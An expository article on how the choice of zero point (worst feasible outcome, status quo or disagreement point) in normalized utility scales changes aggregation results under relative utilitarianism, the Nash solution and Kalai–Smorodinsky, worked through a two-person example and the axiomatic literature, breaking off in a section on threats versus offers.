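# Choosing the lower anchor of a utility scale: worst outcome, status quo or disagreement point

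## How the bottom of a utility scale decides whose preferences count

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning several people's preferences into a single choice for all of them. Governments face it when they compare policies, as do arbitrators settling disputes and engineers building an AI meant to serve many people. A common method gives each person a scale from 0 to 1, scores every option on each scale, and combines the scores, most simply by adding them. The 1 normally goes to the best outcome the person could get. There are three serious candidates for the 0: the worst outcome the decision-maker could bring about, the present state of affairs, and whatever would happen if the people concerned failed to agree. The choice of zero determines how much one person's preferences weigh against another's, so moving it can change the decision even when nobody's preferences have changed.

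### Utility and its arbitrary zero

"Utility" here means numbers that represent a person's preferences over gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the theory in the 1940s, and Nash (1950) gives a compact version in *The Bargaining Problem*. Nash considers prospects, which he calls anticipations. For example, Mr. Smith may expect a Buick tomorrow, or he may expect a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac. Suppose that a person can rank any two prospects, that the ranking never runs in a circle, that anything ranked between two prospects is exactly as good as some gamble between them, and that swapping one prize in a gamble for an equally good one doesn't change how good the gamble is. Then we can give every prospect a number so that better prospects have higher numbers and a gamble's number is the average of its prizes' numbers, weighted by probability.

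If someone prefers C to B and B to A, we can assign 0 to A and 1 to C, then find the probability of getting C (and otherwise A) at which the person finds the gamble exactly as good as having B for certain. If that probability is 0.7, B has a utility of 0.7, and every other outcome gets its number in the same way. Any other starting pair would have worked as well, provided C got the larger number, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature correctly. As Nash states, if u is a utility function for a person, so is au + b for any positive a. The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) uses the standard phrase, that utility is unique "up to a positive affine transformation", and shows that one can always rescale it so that the worst basic outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1.

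The freedom is harmless for one person, since no choice between gambles depends on it, but it becomes a problem when two people's utilities are added. According to the essay *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), one cannot discuss comparing people's utilities within the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory alone, because nothing in it depends on such comparisons. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, who had seen the difficulty long before, on adding one man's happiness to another's: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

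*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) uses a trade negotiation that shows how changing the unit of one side's utility can change the outcome. The European Union and a candidate for membership bargain over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The two utilities add up to 1 whatever the tariff, so the sum gives no guidance. If the Union's utility is instead written as 2(1 − t), which describes the same preferences in a smaller unit, the sum becomes 2 − t. That is largest at a tariff of zero, where the candidate gains nothing from joining. Rules that compare raw gains have the same problem. In Kıbrıs's figures, a rule that gives both sides equal gains sets the tariff at 1/2 with the original utilities and at 2/3 with the rescaled ones.

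Some people may care more than others, and perhaps their utilities should reflect that. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) shows that such differences can change which option wins. Two populations of equal size choose between options a and b. In one population 90% favor a, and in the other only 30% do. If everyone's utility for a is either 1 or −1, with b at 0, the two population averages sum to 0.4 and a wins. If people in the second population care three times as much, the sum is −0.4 and b wins. People would make the same choices among gambles in both cases. According to the paper, a planner can still impose a common scale, but cannot then claim to be maximizing average utility in any meaningful sense. Normalizing the scale is a decision about how to treat people, and the planner needs to defend it as one.

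It is hard to combine people's preferences without deciding how much weight each person gets. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if a group's own preferences are consistent over gambles, and the group goes along with whatever all its members agree on, then it acts as though it were maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from this theorem and notes that it leaves the weights open. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) spells out a converse. When lotteries between outcomes are possible, every point on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes where nobody can gain without somebody else losing, maximizes the weighted sum for some set of weights. So even a rule that never mentions weights can be read as using some, as long as it picks a point on the frontier.

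### The formula, the three zeros and the three rules

Range normalization chooses the weights by fixing two points on each person's scale. With "lower" and "upper" for the person's utilities at those points, an outcome with utility u gets the value

(u − lower) / (upper − lower).

Rewriting the person's utilities as au + b doesn't change the normalized utility, because b drops out of both differences and a cancels in the division. The normalized utility is the outcome's distance from the lower anchor as a fraction of the distance between the two anchors. Each unit of the person's original utility becomes 1 / (upper − lower) units on the new scale, and this is the person's weight.

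Under the worst-outcome anchor, "lower" is the least utility a person gets in any feasible outcome, meaning any outcome the decision-maker could bring about. The list of everyone's worst values is called the anti-utopia point. People may dread different outcomes, so no single outcome need give everyone their worst at once. Theorists also define "feasible" differently. Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of the rule by relaxing the conditions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on social choice in different ways. One version uses the worst option on the present menu, and the other uses the worst option possible in the whole setting, even if it is not on the menu. Earlier, as *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) reports, Dhillon and Mertens assumed a feasible set broad enough to include each person's best and worst alternatives from a "universal" set, while Segal considered only the division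 of an endowment, all of which might go unallocated.

The other two anchors are the status quo, which is the state of affairs when the decision is made, and the no-agreement outcome, which is what would follow if the parties failed to settle. The disagreement point is the list of everyone's utilities at the no-agreement outcome. Writers on bargaining often treat the status quo and the no-agreement outcome as the same. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, for instance, calls the reference point the utility of the "status quo" and then explains it as the players' payoff in the absence of any agreement. The two sometimes coincide, but a failed negotiation can also change the state of affairs. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, if the talks collapse, the old tariff stays in force but the accession process ends.

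Given a zero for each person, three rules are in common use.

- The normalized sum picks the outcome at which the normalized values add up to the most. Its usual name is relative utilitarianism.
- The Nash solution picks the outcome at which the product of everyone's gains over the zero, u − lower, is largest. It needs no upper anchor.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky defended in 1975, picks the efficient outcome at which everybody gets the same fraction of his or her largest possible gain over the zero.

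Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky studied bargaining and set zero at the disagreement point. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) does the same for the normalized sum. But each rule can be computed with any of the three anchors, and trying every combination is the easiest way to separate the effect of the zero from the effect of the rule.

Maximizing the sum of normalized utilities can leave somebody worse off than with no deal at all. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a small example in which two players would each get 0 without a compromise, but the favored compromise gives them −1 and 3. The example divides each player's utilities by their variance, but dividing by the distance from worst to best leads to the same choice. For bargaining, Peitler and Schlag avoid the problem by excluding any outcome that somebody likes less than disagreement before they normalize.

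### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben have to agree on one of two plans, X or Y. The status quo is a third possibility. If they fail to agree, both end up somewhat worse off than they are now. Whoever carries out the decision could also bring about an outcome that neither would ever propose, labeled "horror" here.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 3 |
| Y | 4 | 10 |
| Status quo | 0 | 0 |
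| No agreement | −2 | −8 |
| Horror | −10 | −90 |

For convenience, both scales put the status quo at 0 and the person's best outcome at 10. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so Ben's −90 for the horror describes which gambles he would accept and does not mean that he would suffer nine times as much as Ana. Ana would be indifferent between keeping the status quo and tossing a coin between her best outcome and the horror. Ben would give up the status quo for a gamble between his best outcome and the horror only if his best outcome had a probability of more than 90%.

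Adding the raw numbers gives 13 for X and 14 for Y. Halving all of Ben's numbers would represent the same preferences, but the totals would then be 11.5 and 9, and X would win. So the raw sum is no guide, and the weights need some other basis. Ana gains 6 units and Ben loses 7 when the choice changes from Y to X. The weighted sum therefore favors X when Ana's weight is more than 7/6 (about 1.17) times Ben's, and Y when it is less.

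With the worst outcome as zero, Ana's scale runs from −10 to 10, a distance of 20, and Ben's from −90 to 10, a distance of 100. Their weights are 1/20 and 1/100, a ratio of 5 to 1. X scores 1 for Ana and 0.93 for Ben, Y scores 0.70 and 1, and X wins by 1.93 to 1.70. With the status quo as zero, both distances are 10, so the weights are equal and Y wins by 1.4 to 1.3. With the disagreement point as zero, the distances are 12 and 18, the ratio of weights is 1.5 to 1, and X wins again, by about 1.61 to 1.50.

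If Ana and Ben may use a lottery, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can fall between X and Y. Let p be the probability of X, with Y otherwise. Ana's expected utility is 4 + 6p and Ben's is 10 − 7p. With the status quo as zero, the Nash solution maximizes (4 + 6p)(10 − 7p), which gives p = 8/21, or 38%. Kalai–Smorodinsky sets (4 + 6p)/10 equal to (10 − 7p)/10, which gives p = 6/13, or 46%. The other zeros change only the utilities used in these calculations.

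| Zero at | Distance to best outcome (Ana, Ben) | Weights, Ana to Ben | Normalized sum | Nash: chance of X | Kalai–Smorodinsky: chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 20, 100 | 5 to 1 | X | 100% | 81% |
| Status quo | 10, 10 | 1 to 1 | Y | 38% | 46% |
| No agreement | 12, 18 | 1.5 to 1 | X | 79% | 56% |

The sum changes at a constant rate as p goes from 0 to 1, so one of the ends is always at least as good as any lottery between them, and the choice jumps from one end to the other when the weights cross 7/6. Under the other two rules, the choice changes gradually. Peitler objects to these rules because an arbitrator who strictly prefers a lottery to each of its possible results cannot be maximizing expected utility, since a lottery's value is an average of its results' values. Others accept this inconsistency in order to treat people equally before the draw. Whichever side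 is right about lotteries, Ana does best in each of the last three columns with the worst outcome as zero, next best with no agreement, and worst with the status quo.

### Why the rules move together

When normalized utilities are summed, each person's value for an outcome is u/(upper − lower) minus lower/(upper − lower). The second term is the same for every outcome, so it adds a constant to all the totals and cannot change which is largest. Shifting any one person's utilities up or down therefore leaves a utilitarian ranking unchanged, a property that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls zero independence. The lower anchor affects the ranking only through its distance from the upper one. Moving Ben's zero down from 0 to −90 increases that distance from 10 to 100, so each of his original units shrinks to a tenth of its former value.

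According to the same notes, the Nash product is not zero independent. It has no visible weights either, but they appear in Nash's proof. At the outcome with the largest product of gains, each person's unit can be chosen so that their gain is exactly 1, which makes the solution the point (1, 1). If some other feasible point had utilities adding up to more than 2, a lottery giving a small chance of that point, and otherwise (1, 1), would have a product greater than 1. That is impossible because 1 is the largest product, so (1, 1) also has the largest unweighted sum. Choosing these units means dividing each person's utility by their gain. In the original units, the Nash solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain over the zero at the solution.

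In Ana and Ben's case, with the status quo as zero, the 38% lottery gives Ana a gain of 6.29 and Ben a gain of 7.33. Each person's weight is the inverse of their gain, so Ana's weight is 7/6 of Ben's. This matches the trade between X and Y, since moving toward X takes 7 units of utility from Ben for every 6 it gives Ana. If the no-agreement outcome is zero instead, the same lottery gives Ana a gain of 8.29, which is 2 more than before, and Ben a gain of 15.33, which is 8 more. Her weight is now 1.85 times his, so the solution moves toward X. As it does, Ana's gain rises and Ben's falls, until the ratio returns to 7/6 at 79%. With the horror as zero, the ratio never gets down to 7/6. Even when X is certain and its probability can't rise any further, Ana's gain is 20 and Ben's is 93, so her weight is still 4.65 times his.

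The zero affects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution through the length of each person's scale, as it does the normalized sum. If Ana and Ben get equal fractions of their largest possible gains, they also fall short of their best outcomes by equal fractions, so their sacrifices in original units are proportional to the lengths of their scales. With the status quo as zero, each gives up 3.23 units. With no agreement as zero, Ana gives up 2.63 and Ben 3.94, a ratio of 1 to 1.5. With the worst outcome as zero, Ana gives up 1.14 and Ben 5.68, a ratio of 1 to 5. The same ratios appear in the weights of the normalized sum. A low zero makes any outcome above it count as a large gain for that person, so a rule that equalizes proportional gains favors the other person.

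Some of this holds well beyond two people and two plans. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that under the best-known bargaining solutions, a person gets more when their utility at the disagreement point rises while the feasible set and everyone else's disagreement utilities stay fixed. According to the economist Bossert, Thomson proved this for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions and for the egalitarian rule, which equalizes raw gains. Conversely, a person whose zero drops while the others' stay put should expect to lose.

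When several zeros drop at once, as Ana's and Ben's do, the result depends on whose drops further in proportion. The rules measure this slightly differently. The sum and Kalai–Smorodinsky use the proportional growth in the distance from a person's zero to their best outcome, whereas Nash uses the proportional growth in the gain the person actually receives. The rules can therefore shift in different directions in some cases, but Ben's drop is so much larger than Ana's that the difference does not matter here.

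### Who gains from each choice of zero

The ratio of 5 to 1 depends on the units. If all of Ben's numbers were twice as large, the ratio would be 10 to 1, but the choice would still be X because his stake would have doubled along with his scale. The proportional change in the ratio when the anchor moves does not depend on the units. It arises because the status quo divides the two scales differently. The part above the status quo is what the person could gain, and the part below is what the person could lose before reaching zero. Ben's distance of 100 consists of 10 above and 90 below, while Ana's distance of 20 consists of 10 above and 10 below.

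Moving the zero from the status quo to a lower point divides a person's weight by 1 plus the ratio of their possible loss to their possible gain. If the zero is the horror, the divisor is 1 + 10/10 = 2 for Ana and 1 + 90/10 = 10 for Ben, so their equal weights become 5 to 1 in Ana's favor. If the zero is no agreement, the divisors are 1.2 and 1.8, and the weights become 1.5 to 1. Each person's loss-to-gain ratio concerns only their own gambles, so the calculation doesn't require comparing Ana's feelings with Ben's.

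The worst-outcome anchor gives less weight to people with negative skew, whose worst outcomes lie much further below neutral than their best outcomes lie above it. Ben loses Y under the normalized sum only because he dreads the horror. If his utility for the horror were above about −13, Y would win, even with X, Y and his views of them unchanged.

Setting the status quo as zero removes losses from the weights and favors people with little to gain. Suppose Ana cared only half as much about the two plans relative to the dangers, so that X were worth 5 to her and Y only 2, with the rest of her numbers unchanged. Her scale from the status quo to her best outcome would be half as long and her weight twice as large, so her preference for X over Y would still count for 0.6. A person who is nearly content therefore has the same say over improvements as someone to whom they matter a great deal. Under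 the worst-outcome anchor, Ana's preference would fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

The no-agreement anchor also reflects losses, but only those that a breakdown would cause, and it favors people who would lose little from one. Ana would lose 2 from a breakdown, and Ben would lose 8. If Ben would lose less than 4, the normalized sum would choose Y. The result is the same whether Ben would lose more because he has fewer savings, because he has fewer alternatives, or because Ana arranged it that way.

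## The case for the worst feasible outcome as zero

Supporters of the worst-outcome zero argue that, as a matter of equality, moving one person from their worst feasible outcome to their best should count exactly as much as doing the same for anyone else. Ana's 20 units and Ben's 100 units therefore each become one unit on the common scale. The idea is about as old as modern social choice theory. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) report in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* that Arrow credited the scale to a suggestion by Abraham Kaplan.

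Neither history nor bargaining power affects the weights. Someone who owns a great deal, or who could easily sit out a strike, gets no extra weight for that reason. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, describes the resulting problem as very similar to a bargaining problem, except that no disagreement point is especially important. If we changed Ana's and Ben's figures for the status quo and for no agreement to any values between their figures for the horror and for their best outcomes, the weights would still be 5 to 1.

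The scale also protects against a crude kind of exaggeration. Normalizing cancels any change of units, so Ben would gain nothing by multiplying all his reported utilities by 1,000. He could still gain by misreporting the proportions, for instance by hiding how much he dreads the horror.

### The axioms behind the rule

The background to the formal case is Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of mild-looking conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes the group's ranking of x and y depend only on how its members rank x and y. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) opens by disputing this condition. It argues that evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x has to come from how both of them compare x and y with other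 things. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop the part of Arrow's condition that makes the group ignore how strong people's preferences are, and keep weakened versions of the rest.

They start from people's preferences over lotteries and require the group's own ranking to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. This excludes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which can rank a lottery above each of its possible results. In d'Aspremont and Gevers's restatement, the system has six further axioms.

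- Invariance: rewriting a person's utilities as au + b, with a positive, changes nothing. This excludes the raw sum, which favored Y until we halved Ben's numbers.
- Strong Pareto: if nobody ranks y above x and at least one person prefers x, the group prefers x. This excludes giving anybody a weight of zero or less, which Harsanyi's theorem allows if we assume only that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are.
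- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with one another, the group's ranking stays the same. This excludes dictators, and also any extra weight for particular people because of who they are.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an outcome is redundant if there is some lottery over the other outcomes that everyone finds exactly as good. What people think of redundant outcomes can't affect how the group ranks the others. This excludes methods that award points according to how many options a person ranks lower, and it excludes dividing by the variance of a person's utilities, because adding copies of an option changes the points and the variance.
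- Consistency: suppose that someone who was indifferent between all outcomes acquires preferences, but still doesn't care whether x or y happens. If the group ranked x at least as high as y before, it must continue to do so. This excludes, for example, a bonus for unusual preferences. Under such a bonus, a newcomer who shared most of Ana's opinions could reduce her weight and so reverse a choice in which the newcomer had no stake.
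- Continuity: this is a technical condition that excludes certain sudden jumps in the group's ranking when one person's utility for one outcome changes slightly.

Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all of these when there are at least three people, at least four outcomes and enough variety in people's preferences. The theorem therefore does not strictly apply to Ana and Ben, since they are only two people.

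Some of these axioms are easier to argue about than others. Dhillon concedes that continuity has no clear ethical meaning, and replaces it and consistency with a condition called Extended Pareto. If society is divided into any two groups, each with its own group preference, and both groups prefer p to q, then society must too. The new proof also makes it clearer why the weights depend on ranges. Von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences and the Pareto condition give a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but each weight could still depend on everyone's preferences. Extended Pareto makes a person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences, and anonymity makes the formula the same for everyone. Because redundant outcomes can't matter, the formula can use only the distance between a person's worst and best outcomes, not the number or spacing of the outcomes in between. Doubling someone's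 utilities must change nothing, so doubling the distance must halve the weight, and the weight must be inversely proportional to the distance.

The axioms together make people's utilities comparable, but if one had to be singled out as responsible, Dhillon would choose anonymity, since it rules out using different scales for different people. Critics who want to give Ben more weight because he has more at stake could also accept anonymity if the data included his larger stake, but preferences over gambles don't show it. The theorem proves that equal ranges follow if only those preferences may count, but does not settle whether anything else should count.

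### Which outcomes set the range

Dhillon and Mertens take each person's worst outcome from all possible alternatives, not just the available ones. Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to show why this can be the better choice. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each, and the fifth dies of an illness after long suffering. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the range covers only these two options, each child's worse option scores 0 and the better one scores 1, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the range also includes the possible but unavailable outcomes in which one of the other four children dies, the difference between 1,000 and 1,001 toys becomes a tiny part of the range for these four. Then x still scores 4, but y scores almost 5 and wins.

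A wide set of outcomes can provide information about stakes that a narrow one leaves out. But it also lets a terrible option that nobody would choose change the ranking of good ones. Arrow raised this objection, and d'Aspremont and Gevers think it seems to lose its force if people's preferences stay fixed and the set already contains the worst imaginable outcome for everyone. No outcome added later could then extend the range.

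Their general framework also lets the set of alternatives be either everything conceivably feasible or everything actually feasible in a narrow situation, "perhaps after excluding some alternatives because they violate legal or human rights." Excluding alternatives before normalizing changes the weights. If the horror violates Ana's or Ben's rights and we remove it, their worst remaining outcome is no agreement, and the ratio of weights falls from 5:1 to 1.5:1, the same as with the no-agreement anchor. X still wins here, but excluding outcomes on grounds of justice gives more weight to the people who dread them most.

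Whoever draws up the list of relevant alternatives also gains power. In a related theory by the economist Yves Sprumont, the planner takes this set as given. Peitler and Schlag object that a planner who could handpick the set could justify nearly any decision. They prefer axioms that determine the set, though their own two sets of axioms give different answers, one selecting the menu and the other everything possible.

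Stability over time also matters if governments are to use the rule for long-term policy. In *Intergenerational equity and the discount rate for policy analysis*, Mertens and Rubinchik (2012) use relative utilitarianism to derive the discount rate, which is how much less a government should count a benefit for each year it lies in the future. On a path of steady growth, this rate equals the growth rate of real income per person. The derivation assumes the set of possible policies stays the same over time.

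### Pivato's arbitrator and Pivato's bargainer

Two arguments for the normalized sum come from outside the Arrow tradition. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, proves that the rule is optimal in two senses, but he sets zero at the status quo, not the worst outcome. In his model any change needs unanimous consent, so he considers only bargains that leave nobody below the status quo. He sets 1 at the best a person can get from such a bargain. The arguments can still support the worst-outcome zero because, as he remarks in a footnote, a bargaining rule can serve as a social choice rule if the "status quo" is set at a point of minimal utility for everyone, such as a Hobbesian state of nature. He adds that the two interpretations may call for different axioms.

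The first theorem concerns an arbitrator who compares whole rules for settling disputes. Pivato assumes three things about the arbitrator's preferences. First, the arbitrator prefers one rule to another if it is never worse for anybody and sometimes better for somebody. Second, a preference between two rules doesn't change when we use the same lottery to mix each with a third, even if the odds vary from one dispute to the next. Third, the arbitrator considers all dictatorships equally bad, where a dictatorship is a rule that gives one person the whole possible gain and leaves the others at zero. Under these assumptions, no rule is strictly better than relative utilitarianism. If the arbitrator can compare every pair of rules, relative utilitarianism is at least as good as all the others.

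Ana and Ben's case shows how the proof works. With the status quo as zero, X is worth 1 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben, while Y is worth 0.4 and 1. Compare two lotteries:

| | Chance of the plan | Chance that Ana takes everything | Chance that Ben takes everything | Expected value (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery with X | 40% | 22% | 38% | 0.62, 0.50 |
| Lottery with Y | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.62, 0.50 |

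Both people are indifferent between the lotteries, so the arbitrator treats the lotteries as equally good. Since the two dictatorships are equally bad, it doesn't matter how the rest of the probability is divided between them. A 30% chance of Y therefore improves on dictatorship as much as a 40% chance of X does, which means Y must be the better plan. In general, the plan with the higher normalized sum needs a smaller probability to produce the same improvement.

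With the worst outcome as zero, the same reasoning leads to X, but it needs a stronger assumption. A dictatorship by Ana now leaves Ben at −90, as badly off as he would be in the horror, while a dictatorship by Ben leaves Ana at −10. The arbitrator has to judge the two dictatorships equally bad. One can fairly easily accept that it doesn't matter who gets all the gains when the other person neither gains nor loses. This is harder to accept when the other person ends up at their worst outcome, at least for someone who suspects that Ben's worst outcome is much worse than Ana's.

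The economist Uzi Segal had proved a similar result in 2000, in a model where every member of society comes to favor the rule after moral reflection. Pivato finds that unrealistic because, judging by history, even great champions of democracy tend to think their own dictatorship would be slightly less evil than other people's. He therefore assigns the indifference between dictatorships to a neutral arbitrator.

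His second theorem does not rely on moral feeling. A person expects a long series of future disputes and is equally likely to take each role in each of them, such as landlord or tenant, employer or worker. She would choose the plain sum of utilities if she could choose any rule, but among rules that do not depend on the units in which people report their utilities, relative utilitarianism gives her the highest expected utility. Everyone else in her position would agree, so they could adopt the rule unanimously in advance. They would also need a way to bind themselves, because once a person knows which dispute she is in, she can probably find a rule that suits her better.

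The result depends on Pivato's assumptions that the stakes, meaning the distance from zero to a person's best outcome, are the same on average in every role and independent of the other features of the dispute. He calls these assumptions fairly restrictive. Without them, the best rule is still a weighted sum, but some roles may count for more than others. For example, if tenants usually have more to lose than landlords, someone who might become either would want a rule that favors tenants. The argument therefore supports equal ranges only for people who already expect the stakes to be equal on average.

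### Products, votes and items

A very bad zero is useful for the Nash product too. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, the usual definition, with the status quo as zero, doesn't rank outcomes that leave anybody at or below the status quo. Multiplying the numbers anyway can give the wrong ranking. The no-agreement outcome puts Ana 2 points and Ben 8 points below the status quo, and the product of these losses is 16, which is higher than the status quo's score of 0 even though both people prefer the status quo. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed a "Nash social welfare function" that avoids this problem by measuring everyone's gains from a state that all of them find worse than any of the options. Every option then has a positive score. With the horror as zero, the status quo scores 10 × 90 = 900 and the no-agreement outcome scores 8 × 82 = 656, so the status quo correctly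 ranks higher. Between X and Y, the product with this zero selects X for certain, as relative utilitarianism does.

Normalized utilities are also standard in computational social choice, the branch of computer science that studies voting and the division of goods. Aziz (2019) collects the reasons in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Normalizing makes results independent of units and focuses attention on what fraction of their greatest possible happiness people achieve. Letting each voter spread a total of 1 over the alternatives resembles giving everyone one vote, and it stops people from winning everything by reporting enormous numbers. Normalizing is also convenient, because without some limit on utilities there is little hope of proving that an algorithm gets close to the best possible total.

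Most of these reasons support a common scale, but not specifically one from worst to best. In much of the literature that Aziz describes, each person's utilities for all items add up to 1, which can give different weights than scaling from worst to best. Suppose one voter likes only the first of three options and another likes the first two equally. On a scale from worst to best, each option they like gets a 1. If the values must add up to 1, the second voter's two favorites get only 0.5 each. Requiring a fixed sum also violates Dhillon and Mertens's independence axiom, because adding a copy of a popular option takes points away from the original.

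Aziz adds another reason. If an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible normalized total, no other outcome would still be a Pareto improvement after everybody's utility from it was cut to 90% of its value. This remains true if we multiply any person's utilities by a positive number, so it involves no comparison between people. But it depends on the zero. With the horror as zero, leaving Ana and Ben at the status quo gives them 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.4, or 73% of what X achieves. An algorithm that guaranteed 70% of the best total could therefore meet its guarantee by doing nothing, which would achieve 0% if the status quo were zero.

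### Mild wants and desperate needs

The oldest objection to equal ranges is that some people care more than others. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave an example in 1957, cited in Fleurbaey and Zuber's *Fair Utilitarianism* (2021). A rich person and a poor person face small gambles over one dollar. Gaining the dollar moves each of them from 0 to 1 on their scale, although it may buy the poor person a meal and the rich person would hardly notice it. Larger stakes don't remove the problem. If all of someone's feelings faded to a tenth of their strength, that person would still accept the same gambles and keep the same weight.

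Widening the set of outcomes, as with the toys, answers part of the objection. If the possible outcomes include hunger and comfort for both people, a dollar covers more of the poor person's range than of the rich person's. But this works only if the wider set distinguishes between the two people. It doesn't help somebody who feels everything more intensely than other people do.

Supporters have a different reply for that case. Fleurbaey and Zuber say that John Isbell and Segal proposed treating everyone's best outcomes as equivalent in social evaluation, and everyone's worst outcomes likewise, as a matter of fairness. They never claimed that these outcomes feel the same to everyone. One person, one vote has a similar basis, since nobody supposes that all voters care equally about an election. This is a coherent defense of equal treatment, but it gives up any claim that the normalized sum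 measures how much good an outcome does. A doctor with one dose of painkiller would not normally ignore which patient is in greater pain just because both would rank relief above no relief.

In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if a person's welfare is simply the satisfaction of their preferences, then equal ranges are the only defensible way to compare people. Someone whose preferences are all satisfied can't be more satisfied, however mild those preferences are, so everyone at the top of their scale must be equally well off, and everyone at the bottom equally badly off. Hausman did not think this was a good way to compare how well people's lives are going, and saw it as a reason to doubt that welfare is preference satisfaction. Fleurbaey and Zuber therefore list him among the critics of the scale. People who believe that welfare includes something else, such as pleasure or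 health, can accept his argument and still give Ben's desperate needs more weight, but they then need evidence about that other part of welfare.

### An agreed bad option instead of the very worst

Fleurbaey and Zuber describe the method in general terms, as giving 0 to a "bad" option and 1 to a "good" one. These are usually the worst and best outcomes, but any two will do if everybody prefers the good one. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on a familiar misfortune as the bad option, worth −5 to Ana and −20 to Ben. Their best outcomes are 15 and 30 points above it, so the weights are 2 to 1 and X wins. The horror now scores −0.33 for Ana and −2.33 for Ben. It still ranks last, but making it worse would no longer change either person's weight.

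In return, they have to agree on which misfortune to use. If they had chosen one worth −5 to Ana and −6 to Ben, the ratio would have been 16 to 15 and Y would have won. Each would naturally propose a misfortune that the other dreads more.

The philosopher Matthew Adler keeps the zero at the worst option but moves the 1 from the best option down to a poverty level. That helps with income, which has no obvious maximum, but Fleurbaey and Zuber show that both versions treat cautious people oddly. Suppose Eva is neutral about risk, with utility c from consumption c, and Finn is cautious, with utility √c. Both utilities are 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1. If c = 1 is the best outcome, a little extra consumption adds more to Finn's utility than to Eva's when both consume less than 0.25, and adds less when both consume more. That threshold depends on the shape of the cautious person's utility curve. If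 c = 1 is the poverty line and consumption can go higher, extra consumption close to the line adds only about half as much to Finn's utility as to Eva's. Helping Eva just above the line would then take priority over helping Finn just below it.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose to make marginal utility, the gain from a little extra consumption, equal for everyone at the poverty line. In the example, this doubles Finn's weight. If everyone is risk-averse, each person below the line then has priority over each person above it. They describe their scale as the limit of the 0–1 scale as the good and bad options move closer together. The weight no longer depends on any bad outcome. However, the method needs something like income, which everyone wants more of and which we can measure in the same units for all. A choice between X and Y may not involve anything like that.

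## The case for the status quo as zero

If zero is the status quo, Ana and Ben don't have to argue over which bad outcome to use. Neither of them picked the status quo to give their own preferences more weight, and both know what it is like. To score a plan, Ana only has to say whether it is better or worse than what she has now, and how it compares with the best she could get. She doesn't have to work out how badly a decision-maker could ever treat her.

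The scores also become easier to read. Suppose a plan would lower Ben's utility from 0 to −45. On the scale that starts at the horror, Ben's score for the plan is still 0.45, which looks middling. On the scale that starts at the status quo, it is −4.5, and the minus sign shows that Ben loses. An arbitrator who uses this zero can promise that nobody will end up worse off than they are today, which people can understand without any theory. Where a change requires everyone's consent, as in Pivato's model, only plans that keep this promise can be adopted anyway.

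With the status quo as zero, Ben's dread of the worst outcome doesn't reduce his weight when nobody proposes that outcome. If a plan does put him at risk of it, his dread counts in full. For example, a plan might give Ana her best outcome but carry a 15% risk of putting Ben, and only Ben, at −90, and otherwise leave him where he is. With the worst outcome as zero, Ana gains 0.5 and Ben loses 0.135 on average, so the plan goes ahead. With the status quo as zero, Ana gains 1 and Ben loses 1.35 on average, so the plan is rejected.

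### What separates a threat from an offer

In *Gains from trade* (2013), Stuart Armstrong adds an argument about threats. A group he belonged to at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had looked for a single way to settle negotiations or merge competing moral theories. The group came to favor a weighted sum, but found problems with every way of choosing the weights. The scale from worst to best outcome had the most good properties, though Armstrong calls it "a very silly one". He also says the project never came close to dealing with differences in power between the two sides.

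In his view, the default or status quo most clearly distinguishes a threat from an offer. An offer would leave Ana better off than her default and a threat would leave her worse off, so she wants people to be able to make her credible offers but not credible threats.

Another of his posts, on *extortion and trade negotiations*, describes this as a sequence of moves. A racketeer can leave a shop alone, which is the default, or demand money. The shopkeeper can pay or refuse. After a refusal, the racketeer can burn the shop or give up. This is extortion if the racketeer likes getting the money best, the shopkeeper would rather face no demand than pay, burning the shop is worse for the racketeer than giving up or never making the demand, and the fire leaves the shopkeeper worse off than the default. Without the last condition, the same moves could describe ordinary haggling. A supplier who insists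 on a price and otherwise walks away also makes a threat, but walking away only returns the shopkeeper to the default.

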